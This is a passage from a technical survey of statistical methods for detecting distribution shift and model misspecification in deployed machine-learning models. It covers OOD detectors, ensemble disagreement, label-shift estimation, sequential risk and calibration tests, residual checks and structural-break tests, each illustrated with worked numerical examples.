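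Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks. In one task, the detectors had to give images of new categories a stronger warning than sketches of known categories. All nine had an AUROC below 0.5, so they usually gave the sketches the stronger warning. The maximum softmax probability came closest to chance, at 0.46, while the other eight scored between 0.26 and 0.42.

In another example, the classifier still identified an ostrich correctly, with 98% confidence, after the researchers zoomed in on the photograph. Three newer detectors had rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images from new categories, but two of them rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only about 61%. A system that used these detectors might defer on the correctly classified ostrich and accept an animal it had never learned.

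Yang and colleagues also applied detectors to networks with random weights. The detectors should have done no better than chance, because these networks had not been trained on any images. Instead, the detectors tended to rate blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of their response to altered images must therefore come from the images and the architecture.

The newer detectors had little advantage in detecting new categories when they could not rely on differences in style. On an older collection, the best of them had beaten the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 percentage points of AUROC, but on ImageNet-OOD no detector beat it by as much as one point. The softmax probability was the best of the nine at catching the classifier's mistakes, which agrees with Averly and Chao's results for familiar images.

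Even a detector that reliably flags unusual images may not show what is unusual about them. For example, a score for how far a patient's temperature is from normal can't distinguish a fever from hypothermia. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If many different inputs share the same score, some of them can become more common and others rarer without changing how common each score is, so different shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

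Jaziri and colleagues used five kinds of unfamiliar image in their experiments, such as flipped photographs and butterflies. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an average AUROC of 0.84. But a classifier given only this distance identified the right kind just 50% of the time. They then added noise to each image at several strengths, used another model to remove it, and compared the results by several measures. Given all these measurements, the classifier was right 71% of the time. Combining the scores of existing detectors worked equally well on CIFAR-10, but much less well on ImageNet, where it reached 34% against 62% for the new method. The classifier had to learn from labelled examples of each kind of shift, and all the shifts were changes in the images, so the experiment doesn't show that several scores could reveal concept shift or misspecification.

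### Disagreement between models

An ensemble or a Bayesian posterior provides many predictions ŷ for the same input. Statisticians usually split their total variance into two parts:

Var(ŷ) = E[Var(ŷ | model)] + Var(E[ŷ | model])

The first part is the models' estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast El Niño, points out that both parts depend only on predictions, so forecasters can calculate them before they know the outcome.

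For the same reason, disagreement between models doesn't detect errors they share. For squared error, the models' average error equals the error of their mean prediction plus their variance around that mean, and disagreement measures only the variance. If three models predict risks of 9%, 10% and 11%, the variance is the same whether the true risk is 10% or 30%. The robot's situational confidence avoids this problem by measuring how well the hypotheses explain what a person did, but the person's behavior is information from outside the model.

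The line shows how large the omission can be. Suppose the training set has 10,000 points in [0, 1] and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise then gives the predictions the following standard errors, which measure how much the predictions would vary between equally good training sets.

| Model | Input | Standard error | Structural bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | x = 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.083 |
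| line | x = 2 | 0.005 | 2.17 |
| quadratic | x = 2 | 0.030 | 0 |

At x = 0.5 the line is off by about 80 times its standard error, and at x = 2 by about 400 times. The standard error does grow as the input moves away from the training data, so a very sensitive monitor might respond. But at x = 2 the quadratics, which are right on average, would disagree with one another almost six times as much as the lines would. A system that deferred whenever disagreement exceeded 0.01 would defer if it used the quadratics but act if it used the lines.

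More data reduces the disagreement but leaves the structural bias unchanged. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that a standard measure of disagreement between the classifiers in a posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Their proof assumes a well-specified hypothesis class, where the shrinking is appropriate because the predictions are approaching the truth.

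Li and colleagues raise a related objection to using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, a posterior settles on one set of parameters and disagreement disappears, but unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In their experiment with a Bayesian final layer trained on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection worsened as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a single model.

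### When disagreement does predict error

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that whether disagreement rises after a shift depends on how one estimates it, because most methods are calibrated only for data like those in training. For example, in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), five networks with different random seeds predicted what an agent would observe after a series of actions, each starting from the same situations. When the actions resembled those in training, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was 0.678. When the actions were random, it was 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no indication of which predictions were worst. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better overall.

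Disagreement can also rank errors well but leave many undetected. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies ensembles of language models that stand in for human users. For estimated differences, such as the gap between two answers, disagreement separated invalid from valid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87. Of the estimates that a statistical test could settle, 63.7% were invalid. Sending the 20% of estimates with the most disagreement to humans reduced the invalid share of the rest only to 54.8%.

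The main problem was that the models were wrong together so often that humans would have needed to check far more than a fifth of the settled estimates. Even with a perfect ranking, where every estimate in the fifth sent to humans was invalid, 54.6% of the rest would still be invalid. Humans could use disagreement between the models to decide which estimates to check first, but not how many to check.

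### Can an uncertainty estimate include bias?

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias. A model's expected squared error is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the squared bias of the average prediction, and the variance of predictions around that average. Disagreement estimates only the variance. The squared bias ends up in the noise estimate, as it did for straight lines fitted to a curve.

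Jiménez and colleagues agree with Heiss and colleagues that flexible enough models can remove structural bias, but they point to another kind, estimation bias. Training on limited data requires regularisation, which discourages complicated functions. This can pull predictions systematically away from the truth, even when the hypothesis class contains the true function.

They illustrated this with a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks in an ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations and modeled their errors as noise. Their predictions agreed closely, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were badly wrong.

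Jiménez and colleagues add that an ensemble captures only part of the variance, because its members usually learn from the same data and differ only in random choices during training, such as their initial weights. To measure the full variance, they trained ten networks on each of 20 independent data sets. The ordinary ensemble and the other methods they tested all underestimated it.

Jain and Bates are more favourable to ensembles. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted versions of their data and found that randomness in training accounted for most of the variance in several classification tasks. The two groups agree that ensembles leave out the effect of a different data set, but disagree on how much this matters. Both may be right, since they tested different tasks. Even a perfect estimate of the variance would not measure bias.

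In safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove, but the estimates may be too high even for that. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses ensembles whose training data leave some directions of the model undetermined. In those directions, disagreement comes from the initial random weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance, although the ensemble has learned nothing new, and the resulting estimate may be far above the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian learner.

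*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a partial defence based on a stricter form of calibration. Ordinary calibration requires that 20% of all cases given a 20% risk have the outcome. Hoarau's "epistemic calibration" requires this separately for every pattern of predictions within the ensemble. Suppose all the models give one group of patients a 20% risk, while for another group half the models give 10% and half give 30%. If the ensemble is epistemically calibrated, 20% of the patients in each group become ill.

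This leads to an impossibility theorem. Once we know the average prediction, disagreement in an epistemically calibrated ensemble gives no further information about the outcome, so it can't reveal bias in the average. But disagreement does measure how far a randomly chosen model is likely to be from the observed frequency. In the second group, every model is wrong by 10 percentage points about the frequency of illness, so the average squared error is 0.01, which is also the variance of the predictions.

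Hoarau presents the result as complementary to the critique by Jiménez and colleagues. They measure bias against the true probability for each individual input, while Hoarau compares predictions with the average frequency among all inputs that get the same predictions. The difference matters for the disease with two symptoms if every model gives every patient a 50% risk and half the patients are ill. The ensemble is then epistemically calibrated and its disagreement is correctly zero, even though a richer class could predict every case with certainty.

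Engineers can test for epistemic calibration, and Hoarau's results suggest that a model with the wrong hypothesis class will sometimes fail the test. Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between categories, was almost perfectly calibrated on simple data that suited it. On tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, it was among the worst calibrated of the standard methods. But the test compares predictions with outcomes, so an operator can't repeat it after a shift until new outcomes arrive. The defence therefore justifies trusting disagreement only on data like the test data.

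### Changes in predicted labels

The easiest signal to monitor is often how frequently a classifier predicts each class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic whose model uses X-rays to predict pneumonia. The model normally predicts it for 0.1% of patients, but one January it predicts it for 5%. Since the model has not changed, the X-rays must have, and the clinic wants to know whether pneumonia has become more common.

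Consider a screening test with 90% sensitivity, so that it is positive for 90% of ill people, and 90% specificity, so that it is negative for 90% of healthy ones. If a share p of the population is ill, the share of positive results is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

When 5% of people are ill, 14% test positive. If the share of positives rises to 26%, solving the equation for the share who are ill gives p = 20%. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of categories. They use labelled training data to estimate a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each category for each true one. They prove that the estimated frequencies of the categories approach the true values as the data accumulate, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate.

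The proof requires label shift, under which sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Every category must also appear in the training data, and the predictions must differ enough between categories for the equations to have a single solution. A test that was positive for half of ill people and half of healthy ones would provide no information.

The frequencies can't confirm that last condition. If 5% of people are still ill but specificity has fallen to about 77%, perhaps because a harmless new virus also triggers the test, the share of positives is again 26%. The two explanations have very different consequences for someone who tests positive:

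| Situation | People who are ill | Positive results | Chance that a positive person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the change | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| disease becomes more common | 20% | 26% | 69% |
| specificity falls to about 77% | 5% | 26% | 17% |

A clinic that assumed label shift would more than double its estimate of the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, but in the last case it should nearly halve that estimate.

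Changes can also cancel out. Suppose 20% of people are now ill, but with a new strain that the test misses 70% of the time. The share of positives is still 14%, so the monitor gives no warning.

A change in predicted labels is useful as a general alarm, but it can't identify which kind of shift occurred. The share of positives would also rise under covariate shift if older patients, whose risk is higher, became more common. Rabanser and colleagues found that monitoring a classifier's output probabilities worked well for detecting many kinds of shift, including those that break the assumption of label shift.

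### Which signals respond to which faults

The table compares the five signals. The column for concept shift assumes the inputs stay the same, and the last column assumes nothing has changed since training.

| Signal | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Misspecified class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on inputs | responds, whether or not the shift is harmful | responds if the outcomes have different typical inputs | no response | no response |
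| Distance in feature space | responds if the network's features reflect the change | average may change, though single inputs look familiar | no response | no reliable response |
| Low softmax confidence | responds if the new inputs are hard to assign to a known category | average may change if some outcomes are harder to predict | no response | may be low, but looks like noise |
| Disagreement between models | often rises away from the training data, but may stay too small | average may change if the models disagree more about some outcomes | no response | shrinks as data accumulate, while the bias remains |
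| Frequencies of predicted labels | respond if the new inputs get different predictions | respond if the classifier can tell the outcomes apart | no response | no response |

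## What warnings from observed outcomes detect

A few days after each prediction, the hospital learns whether the patient developed sepsis. It can then measure how wrong the model was, and so detect a change like the rise of the curve in case B. Outcomes can also reveal the misfit in case C, where nothing changes, but the hospital has to compare them with the model's predictions. Looking for a change in the model's errors would not reveal the misfit, because the errors stay the same.

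### Tracking the loss

The simplest signal is the model's average loss over time. The average fluctuates by chance, so someone who checks it after every case will eventually see a bad run. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed that an ordinary test with a 10% false alarm rate quickly exceeds that rate if the user repeats it as data arrive. They designed a test that keeps false alarms within the chosen rate however often the user checks.

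Let R_S be the model's expected loss on data like those in training, R_T its expected loss in use, and ε the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The null hypothesis is

R_T ≤ R_S + ε

The test calculates an upper bound on R_S from labelled data held back from training, and updates a lower bound on R_T with each new outcome. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the user chooses, such as 5%.

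Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of 1,000 held-back cases, and the upper bound on its error rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the error rate in use is above 17.5%. An error rate of 17% would probably never trigger it, although the true increase is more than the user wanted to tolerate.

An alarm justifies concluding that the loss has risen by more than ε. Podkopaev and Ramdas present it as a reason to consider retraining or re-evaluating the model. It doesn't show why the loss rose, since cases B and D would both trigger an alarm. Case C would not trigger one, because the line's structural bias is part of both R_S and R_T.

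The benefit of ignoring causes is that the test doesn't warn about harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a network handwritten digits that they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with zigzags. Only moving the digits consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points, although a person would think it the least harmful of these changes.

If the data keep drifting, the test tracks the average loss over all cases since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and 30% afterwards. The overall average doesn't pass 15% until 334 more cases have arrived, even without allowing for uncertainty. To react faster, a user can start a new test at every case and stop when any test raises an alarm. False alarms will then occur eventually, but if each test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the average wait for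 one is at least 1,000 cases.

A user can also replace R_S + ε with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents another sequential test for breaches of a limit on risk. A fixed limit can catch a model that was inadequate from the start, but it can't separate structural bias from noise. If the noise in case C has a standard deviation of 0.1, the line's average squared error is 0.0156, of which noise contributes 0.01. A correct model would have the same loss if the noise were slightly larger.

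### Why loss is a poor detector of drift

The world can change while a model's loss stays steady. In their survey of concept drift, Hinder and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's loss is unsuitable for detecting drift in general, because it detects only changes that affect that model's errors. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) had examined the theory behind this, pointing out that a fixed model's loss and the best possible model can each change while the other stays the same.

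Both are easy to produce with the curve and the line. If the noise doubles, the loss rises but x² is still the best prediction. Now suppose instead that every gap between the curve and the line keeps its size but changes sign, so that the curve lies above the line in the middle and below it at both ends. The correct quadratic is now 2x − 1/3 − x², but the line's average squared error is still 1/180 plus the noise.

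The connection between drift and loss also depends on the hypothesis class. Hinder and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently flexible class of probabilistic classifiers scored by squared error, a single model can do well both before and after a change if and only if p(y | x) stays the same. In linear regression, a change in the inputs alone can rule out such a model. In Case D, for example, the best line changes although the curve stays the same. When the class may be wrong, a benefit from retraining is therefore weak evidence of concept shift.

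### Bets that the order matters

A more general test for change checks whether the order of the observations matters. A sequence is exchangeable if rearranging it in any way doesn't change its probability. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but a sequence whose distribution changes halfway through usually isn't, because its later observations tend to differ from its earlier ones.

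Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use this idea to decide when a model needs retraining. They first give each observation a score α, such as the outcome minus the model's prediction. They then compare the newest score with all the scores so far, using the conformal p-value

pₙ = (number of αᵢ < αₙ + θₙ × number of αᵢ = αₙ) / n

Here θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the newest of 100 scores is larger than 90 of the others, the p-value is slightly above 0.9. When the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

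The test is a bet against that uniform distribution. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5 + p after each observation, so she gains when p is above 0.5. If p is uniform, the multiplier averages exactly 1 and the bet is fair. But if the model starts to predict too low and the p-values stay near 0.9, each one multiplies her capital by about 1.4, and fourteen of them turn 1 into about 111. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c when the data are exchangeable. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

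Vovk and colleagues tested a strategy that divides the capital between bets on high p-values, bets on low ones and no bet. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. With a small neural network and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines. It rose to 88 when they ignored the sign of the errors. With a score based only on a wine's distance from the training inputs, the delay was 29, but that score doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse.

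### Why a stable misfit raises no alarm

In case C, each score depends on a single point, and all the points come from the same distribution. The newest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier ones, so the p-values are uniform and the bettor has no pattern to exploit. The same would be true of a model that predicted 1,000 for every input. All its errors would be close to −1,000, but the newest would be no more likely to rank high than low, so an exchangeability test is no more likely to raise an alarm for this model than for a perfect one. The econometricians' argument that a wrong model doesn't suffer forecast failure in a stable world also relies on the model's past and present errors having the same distribution.

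The test also misses a change that happened before monitoring began. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier trained on data in which 25% of cases belonged to one category, then used it on data in which 75% did. The test found no evidence of a shift when all its data came from the new population, although accuracy had dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Even when 100 cases from the old population came first, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of runs. Vovk and colleagues reduce this problem by starting the test on data held back from training. Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test doesn't need the change to happen during monitoring, because it compares the loss with a benchmark from training.

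The evidence can also fade, because as observations from the new distribution accumulate, each new one is increasingly compared with others like it, and the p-values drift back towards uniform. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, note that if the change comes early and the stream keeps growing, the few observations from before the change become a negligible share of the data. They prove an impossibility theorem based on this, so they study the best achievable detection delay only for changes that come later and later in the stream.

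Late changes cause a different problem, since the bettor tends to lose capital before the change occurs. With the multiplier 0.5 + p, her capital typically shrinks by about 4% per observation, so after 100 observations without a change she has roughly 1% of it left. She has to win back what she lost before she can reach the threshold. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of a standard test can grow in proportion to the time before the change. To reduce the delay, they start new bets at every observation and combine them with weights that control the probability of a false alarm. In simulations, this shortened the delay by a factor of up to about 350.

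### Bets against the model's own forecasts

The same betting method can test the model itself if the p-values come from its forecasts. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) apply it to forecasts that give a probability distribution for the outcome in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. Their test uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast is a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, an outcome of 12 has a PIT of 0.84. The PIT values are uniform if outcomes fall below each forecast's 10% mark 10% of the time, below its 20% mark 20% of the time, and so on.

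A model that has always predicted too low produces mostly high PIT values from the first day. A bettor can profit from them immediately, whereas conformal p-values would stay uniform because the new errors resemble the old ones. The sequential approach also helps when a bias changes direction. Arnold and colleagues describe weather forecasts that are biased one way for six months and the other way for the next six. The PIT values for the whole year could look uniform, but following the evidence as it accumulated could have revealed the first bias in time. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies such tests to inflation forecasts and tracks when evidence of poor calibration builds up.

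Uniform PIT values still don't show that the hypothesis class is right. Suppose the designer in case C estimates the noise from the line's errors. The forecast is then a bell curve around the line with a standard deviation of 0.125, although the true noise is 0.1. The line is too high in the middle of the range and too low at the ends, and the wider bell curve allows for both kinds of error. The distribution of the PIT values differs from uniform by only about 0.01. With 10,000 points, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a difference of about 0.014 to reject uniformity, so it would probably miss the misfit.

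### Looking for patterns in the errors

Sorting the errors by input makes the misfit obvious. In case C the residual (the outcome minus the prediction) averages zero over the whole range, but it averages −0.074 in the middle third and +0.037 in the outer thirds. With 10,000 points, about 3,333 lie in the middle third, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives their average a standard error of 0.0017. That average is therefore about 43 standard errors below zero. With only 100 points in total, it would still be more than four standard errors below zero.

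Ramsey's RESET test, which the economist James Ramsey published in 1969, looks for such patterns in a regression without requiring the user to choose a region. *Functional Form Tests*, part of an online guide to data analysis, sets out the steps:

1. Fit the original model and record its predictions ŷ.
2. Fit a second model that also includes ŷ² and ŷ³ as inputs.
3. Use an F-test to check whether the extra terms reduce the squared errors by more than chance would explain.

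In case C, ŷ is x − 1/6, so ŷ² supplies the missing x² term and the second model fits the curve exactly. The total squared error over the 10,000 points falls from about 156 to 100. This gives an F-statistic of about 2,780, compared with a threshold of 3 for significance at the 5% level.

| Check on 10,000 points | Line (case C) | Quadratic, same data |
|---|---|---|
| average squared error | 0.0156 in every period | 0.0100 in every period |
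| conformal p-values | uniform | uniform |
| average residual, whole range | 0 | 0 |
| average residual, middle third | −0.074, about 43 standard errors | close to 0 |
| RESET F-statistic | about 2,780 | about 1 |

A significant result shows that something is wrong with the model but not which variable or functional form is at fault. The test can also miss serious errors. For the disease that requires exactly one of two symptoms, the additive model predicts 50% for everyone, so ŷ² and ŷ³ are also constant and add no information. Grouping the patients by their combination of symptoms would reveal residuals of +0.5 in two groups and −0.5 in the other two.

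*Functional Form Tests* lists omitted variables among the faults that RESET detects, but RESET can detect an omission only if it makes the residuals vary with the recorded inputs. If the immune disorder that the hospital doesn't record is equally common among all kinds of patients, the residuals will show no such pattern, and no check on the recorded inputs can find it.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

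Bayesian statisticians usually look for misfit with a posterior predictive check. They draw parameters from the posterior, use them to simulate new data sets, and check whether the real data look like the simulated ones. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) list three ingredients of any predictive check: a distribution that generates the simulated data, a diagnostic that reduces a data set to one number, and real data for comparison.

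The diagnostic largely determines what the check can find. In case C, the overall average residual and the average squared residual would look normal, because the fitting procedure has already matched them to the data, but the average residual in the middle third would be far outside the simulated range. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends checking subgroups that the model doesn't include, and warns that there is no general way to choose the checks. It favours "severe tests", which a model will probably fail if it is wrong about what the user most needs to know.

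Another weakness of the standard check is that it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. The simulated data then resemble the real data partly because the model was fitted to the real data. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, demonstrated this with a regression that had 50 observations and 100 coefficients. When the prior allowed large coefficients, the model overfitted badly, but the standard check still passed it. A check against data held back from fitting correctly rejected it.

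*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out that holding data back leaves less for fitting, which may reduce the power to detect misspecification. This hardly matters for a large stream of hospital records, since every new patient provides a fresh test.

Whether a check detects a wrong assumption also depends on how the simulated data are generated. Dutta and Moran studied a model that explains ten measurements by two hidden factors and assumes that each factor follows a bell curve. In their simulation, the true factors formed two clusters. The model failed the check when data were simulated from the assumed bell curves, but passed when data were simulated from factors estimated from the real observations. The model still contained the wrong assumption, but the second method didn't use it to generate data.

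A failed check needs further diagnosis. *Simulation-Based Inference* notes that when a neural network has estimated the posterior, a failure can mean that the network had too few training examples rather than that the simulator is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* adds that a failure may offer little guidance on how to build a better model.

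### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

All these signals depend on outcomes that an operator may not have. If a model makes 100 predictions a day and each outcome takes 30 days to appear, the model will make 3,000 predictions after a sudden change before the first relevant outcome arrives. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test remains valid with delayed outcomes, but the delay postpones the alarm. The test also needs at least some labelled data, and MAPIE, a software library that implements it, refers users with few labels to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

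A prediction can lead to a decision that prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly rejects a whole group of reliable applicants, the record of granted loans will contain no sign of the mistake.

In medicine, a correct prediction can look wrong because doctors act on it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, which is right for patients without early treatment. Doctors respond with antibiotics that halve the risk, so 150 patients fall ill instead of 300, and a calibration test would show that the model overestimates risk. If a new microbe then doubled the untreated risk to 60%, 300 of the treated patients would fall ill. The model would look perfectly calibrated, even though its 30% prediction would be only half the true risk for untreated patients.

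*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses this problem for TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Clinicians' trust in the system may change as they gain experience with it, which would change outcomes even if the disease and the patients stayed the same. Looking only at patients whom clinicians chose not to treat doesn't fully solve the problem, because clinicians may have had good reasons to think those patients were healthier than the model could tell.

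### Which outcome-based signals respond to which faults

The table assumes that outcomes arrive promptly and that predictions don't affect them. The last column assumes that nothing has changed since training. The table omits weighted versions of the exchangeability test, such as the one by Prinster and colleagues, which are designed to identify a cause.

| Signal | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Misspecified class |
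|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with training | responds if the new inputs are harder to predict | responds if the outcomes that become common are harder to predict | responds if errors grow | no response |
| Loss compared with a fixed limit | responds if the loss passes the limit | responds if the loss passes the limit | responds if the loss passes the limit | responds if bias and noise together exceed the limit |
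| Exchangeability test on errors | responds if the distribution of errors changes, even for the better | responds if the distribution of errors changes | responds if the distribution of errors changes | no response |
| Calibration test on PIT values | responds if forecasts are miscalibrated on the new inputs | responds if forecasts become miscalibrated | responds if forecasts become miscalibrated | responds unless the errors cancel out or pass for noise |
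| Residual patterns and predictive checks | respond if the model fits the new inputs badly | respond if the outcomes typical of an input change | respond if the change affects the chosen diagnostic | respond if the diagnostic covers the misfit |

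## Whether data can tell a changed world from a wrong model

A monitor that compares a model's new errors with its old ones can't detect that the model was wrong from the start. Some tests for change can also signal a change when only the model is wrong. Econometricians have studied this problem because they usually have a single history of an economy and want to know whether it changed partway through.

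### Breaks that never happened

A structural break is a date at which the coefficients of a regression change. Economists rarely know the date in advance, so the widely used sup-Wald test checks every date except those near either end of the sample. For each date, it measures the difference between the coefficients estimated from earlier data and those estimated from later data, relative to the margin of error. It signals a break if the largest of these relative differences exceeds a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to a set rate, such as 5%.

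Abi Morshed, Andreou and Boldea (2016), in *Structural Break Tests Robust to Regression Misspecification*, prove that the usual threshold is wrong if the regression omits a variable correlated with the ones it includes. The right threshold then depends on the data and on what the regression omits, so the user can't look it up in a standard table. The usual correction for errors with unequal variances doesn't solve the problem.

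They were mainly concerned with omitted lags, which are earlier values of the series that the regression leaves out. Suppose this month's figure depends on the figures for the previous four months, but the regression includes only the previous month's. The missing influences persist, so the regression tends to err in the same direction for several months. A long run of these errors can look like a change in the coefficients.

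Abi Morshed and colleagues measured the effect by simulating thousands of series that depended on four lags and had no break. With a one-lag regression, the test signalled a break in 43% to 62% of them, although the intended rate was 5%. The rate was higher for longer series. In the setting with the weakest dependence between months, it rose from 43% with 100 observations to 51% with 1,000. Adding a second lag to the regression lowered the rate, but only to between 33% and 50%.

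A wrong functional form did less damage. When the regression used the square of an input instead of the input itself, the false alarm rate was about 21% with 100 observations and 12% to 14% with 1,000. Even the correct regression gave false alarms about 10% of the time in this setting, because its errors were correlated over time. Omitting an input unrelated to the included ones did no harm in large samples, as the theorem suggests.

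Abi Morshed and colleagues recommend also testing for a break in the series' unconditional mean. This test compares the average before each date with the average after it, and allows for correlation between successive observations. It involves no regression, so there are no lags to omit. On the same four-lag series, its false alarm rate was between 9% and 23%, and no more than 13% with 1,000 observations. These rates are still above the intended 5%, but the test was far more reliable.

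However, the two tests detect different changes. Suppose each month's value is α plus β times the previous month's value, plus noise. The long-run mean is α/(1 − β), which is 2 if α is 1 and β is 0.5. If α then falls to 0.5 and β rises to 0.75, the mean is still 2. The relation between one month and the next has changed, but a test on the mean can't detect it.

### Unemployment and interest rates

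The difference matters for real data. Abi Morshed and colleagues tested monthly changes in the US unemployment rate from 1960 to 2014. Where the table gives two results, the first is from a search that excludes 10% of the sample at each end, and the second is from a search that excludes 5% at each end.

| Test | Break found |
|---|---|
| regression on 1 earlier month | December 1969 |
| regression on 4 earlier months | none, or November 2010 |
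| regression on 12 earlier months | May 2009, or September 2011 |
| unconditional mean | none |

The large number of women joining the labour force could plausibly explain the 1969 break. But the break disappears when the regression includes more lags, and the later breaks come about forty years after it. Abi Morshed and colleagues suggest that the break may be spurious, or that the short-run relation between months changed without affecting the long-run average, but these tests can't determine which.

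Their results for interest rates were initially similar. Regressions found breaks in 1974, 1980 or 2008, depending on the number of lags, and the test on the mean found none. But in the journal version, *Structural break tests robust to regression misspecification* (2018), both kinds of test found a break in the mean of interest rates, so this result is a poor example of a false alarm. For the other two series, the test on the mean still found no break, while the regressions sometimes did, on dates that varied with the choice of lags.

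Regression tests can also respond to a change in the inputs. Abi Morshed and colleagues found that average hours worked, one of their predictors of unemployment, shifted in 1985. They warn that the usual test is unreliable after such a shift, even if the relation between the predictors and unemployment stayed the same.

### When the best model changes but the relation does not

In their 2022 paper, Hinder and colleagues give a name to a change that makes one model in a hypothesis class inadequate for two periods. Let H be the class, and let L₁(h) and L₂(h) be the expected losses of a model h in the two periods. There is H-model drift if, for some positive number C, every h in H satisfies at least one of these conditions:

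L₁(h) > inf L₁ + C  or  L₂(h) > inf L₂ + C

Here inf L₁ and inf L₂ are the lowest losses the class can achieve in the first and second periods. Every model in the class is therefore clearly worse than the best available in at least one period.

The class of lines has H-model drift in case D because each interval has a different best line, even though the curve never changes. The best single line for both intervals, 2x − 2/3, has a squared error of 16/180 on each, which is 16 times the error of that interval's own best line. The class of quadratics has no H-model drift, because x² fits both intervals.

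In a more extreme example by Hinder and colleagues, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is positive exactly when they have the same sign. In the first period x₁ is always negative, so the outcome is positive whenever x₂ is negative. A classifier with a straight boundary can learn this perfectly. In the second period x₁ is always positive, and the same classifier gets every case wrong. The relation between the inputs and the outcome hasn't changed, but the classifier made no errors in the first period that could have revealed the misfit.

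These examples depend on the hypothesis class being too simple. If the class is flexible enough, H-model drift and concept shift always occur together, by Hinder and colleagues' theorem on when one classifier can do well in both periods. They count decision trees and k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar past cases) as flexible enough, but not linear regression or classifiers with straight boundaries.

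They also worked out when a change in loss reveals a change in the best model. The table combines their results for classes with a single best model.

| If this happens | then this follows | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| the relation changes | the best model in the class changes | the class is flexible enough |
| the best model in the class changes | the relation has changed | the class is flexible enough |
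| the best model in the class changes | the old best model's loss rises | the lowest achievable loss has not fallen |
| the old best model's loss rises | the best model in the class has changed | the lowest achievable loss has not risen |

An engineer can check the last condition by retraining on new data. In case D, retraining the line brings its error back to 1/180, so the lowest achievable loss is the same as before and the best line must have changed. If the noise had doubled instead, retraining would not have reduced the loss. But retraining the line in case B also brings its error back to 1/180, so an engineer can tell from the loss that the best line has changed, but not whether the curve has.

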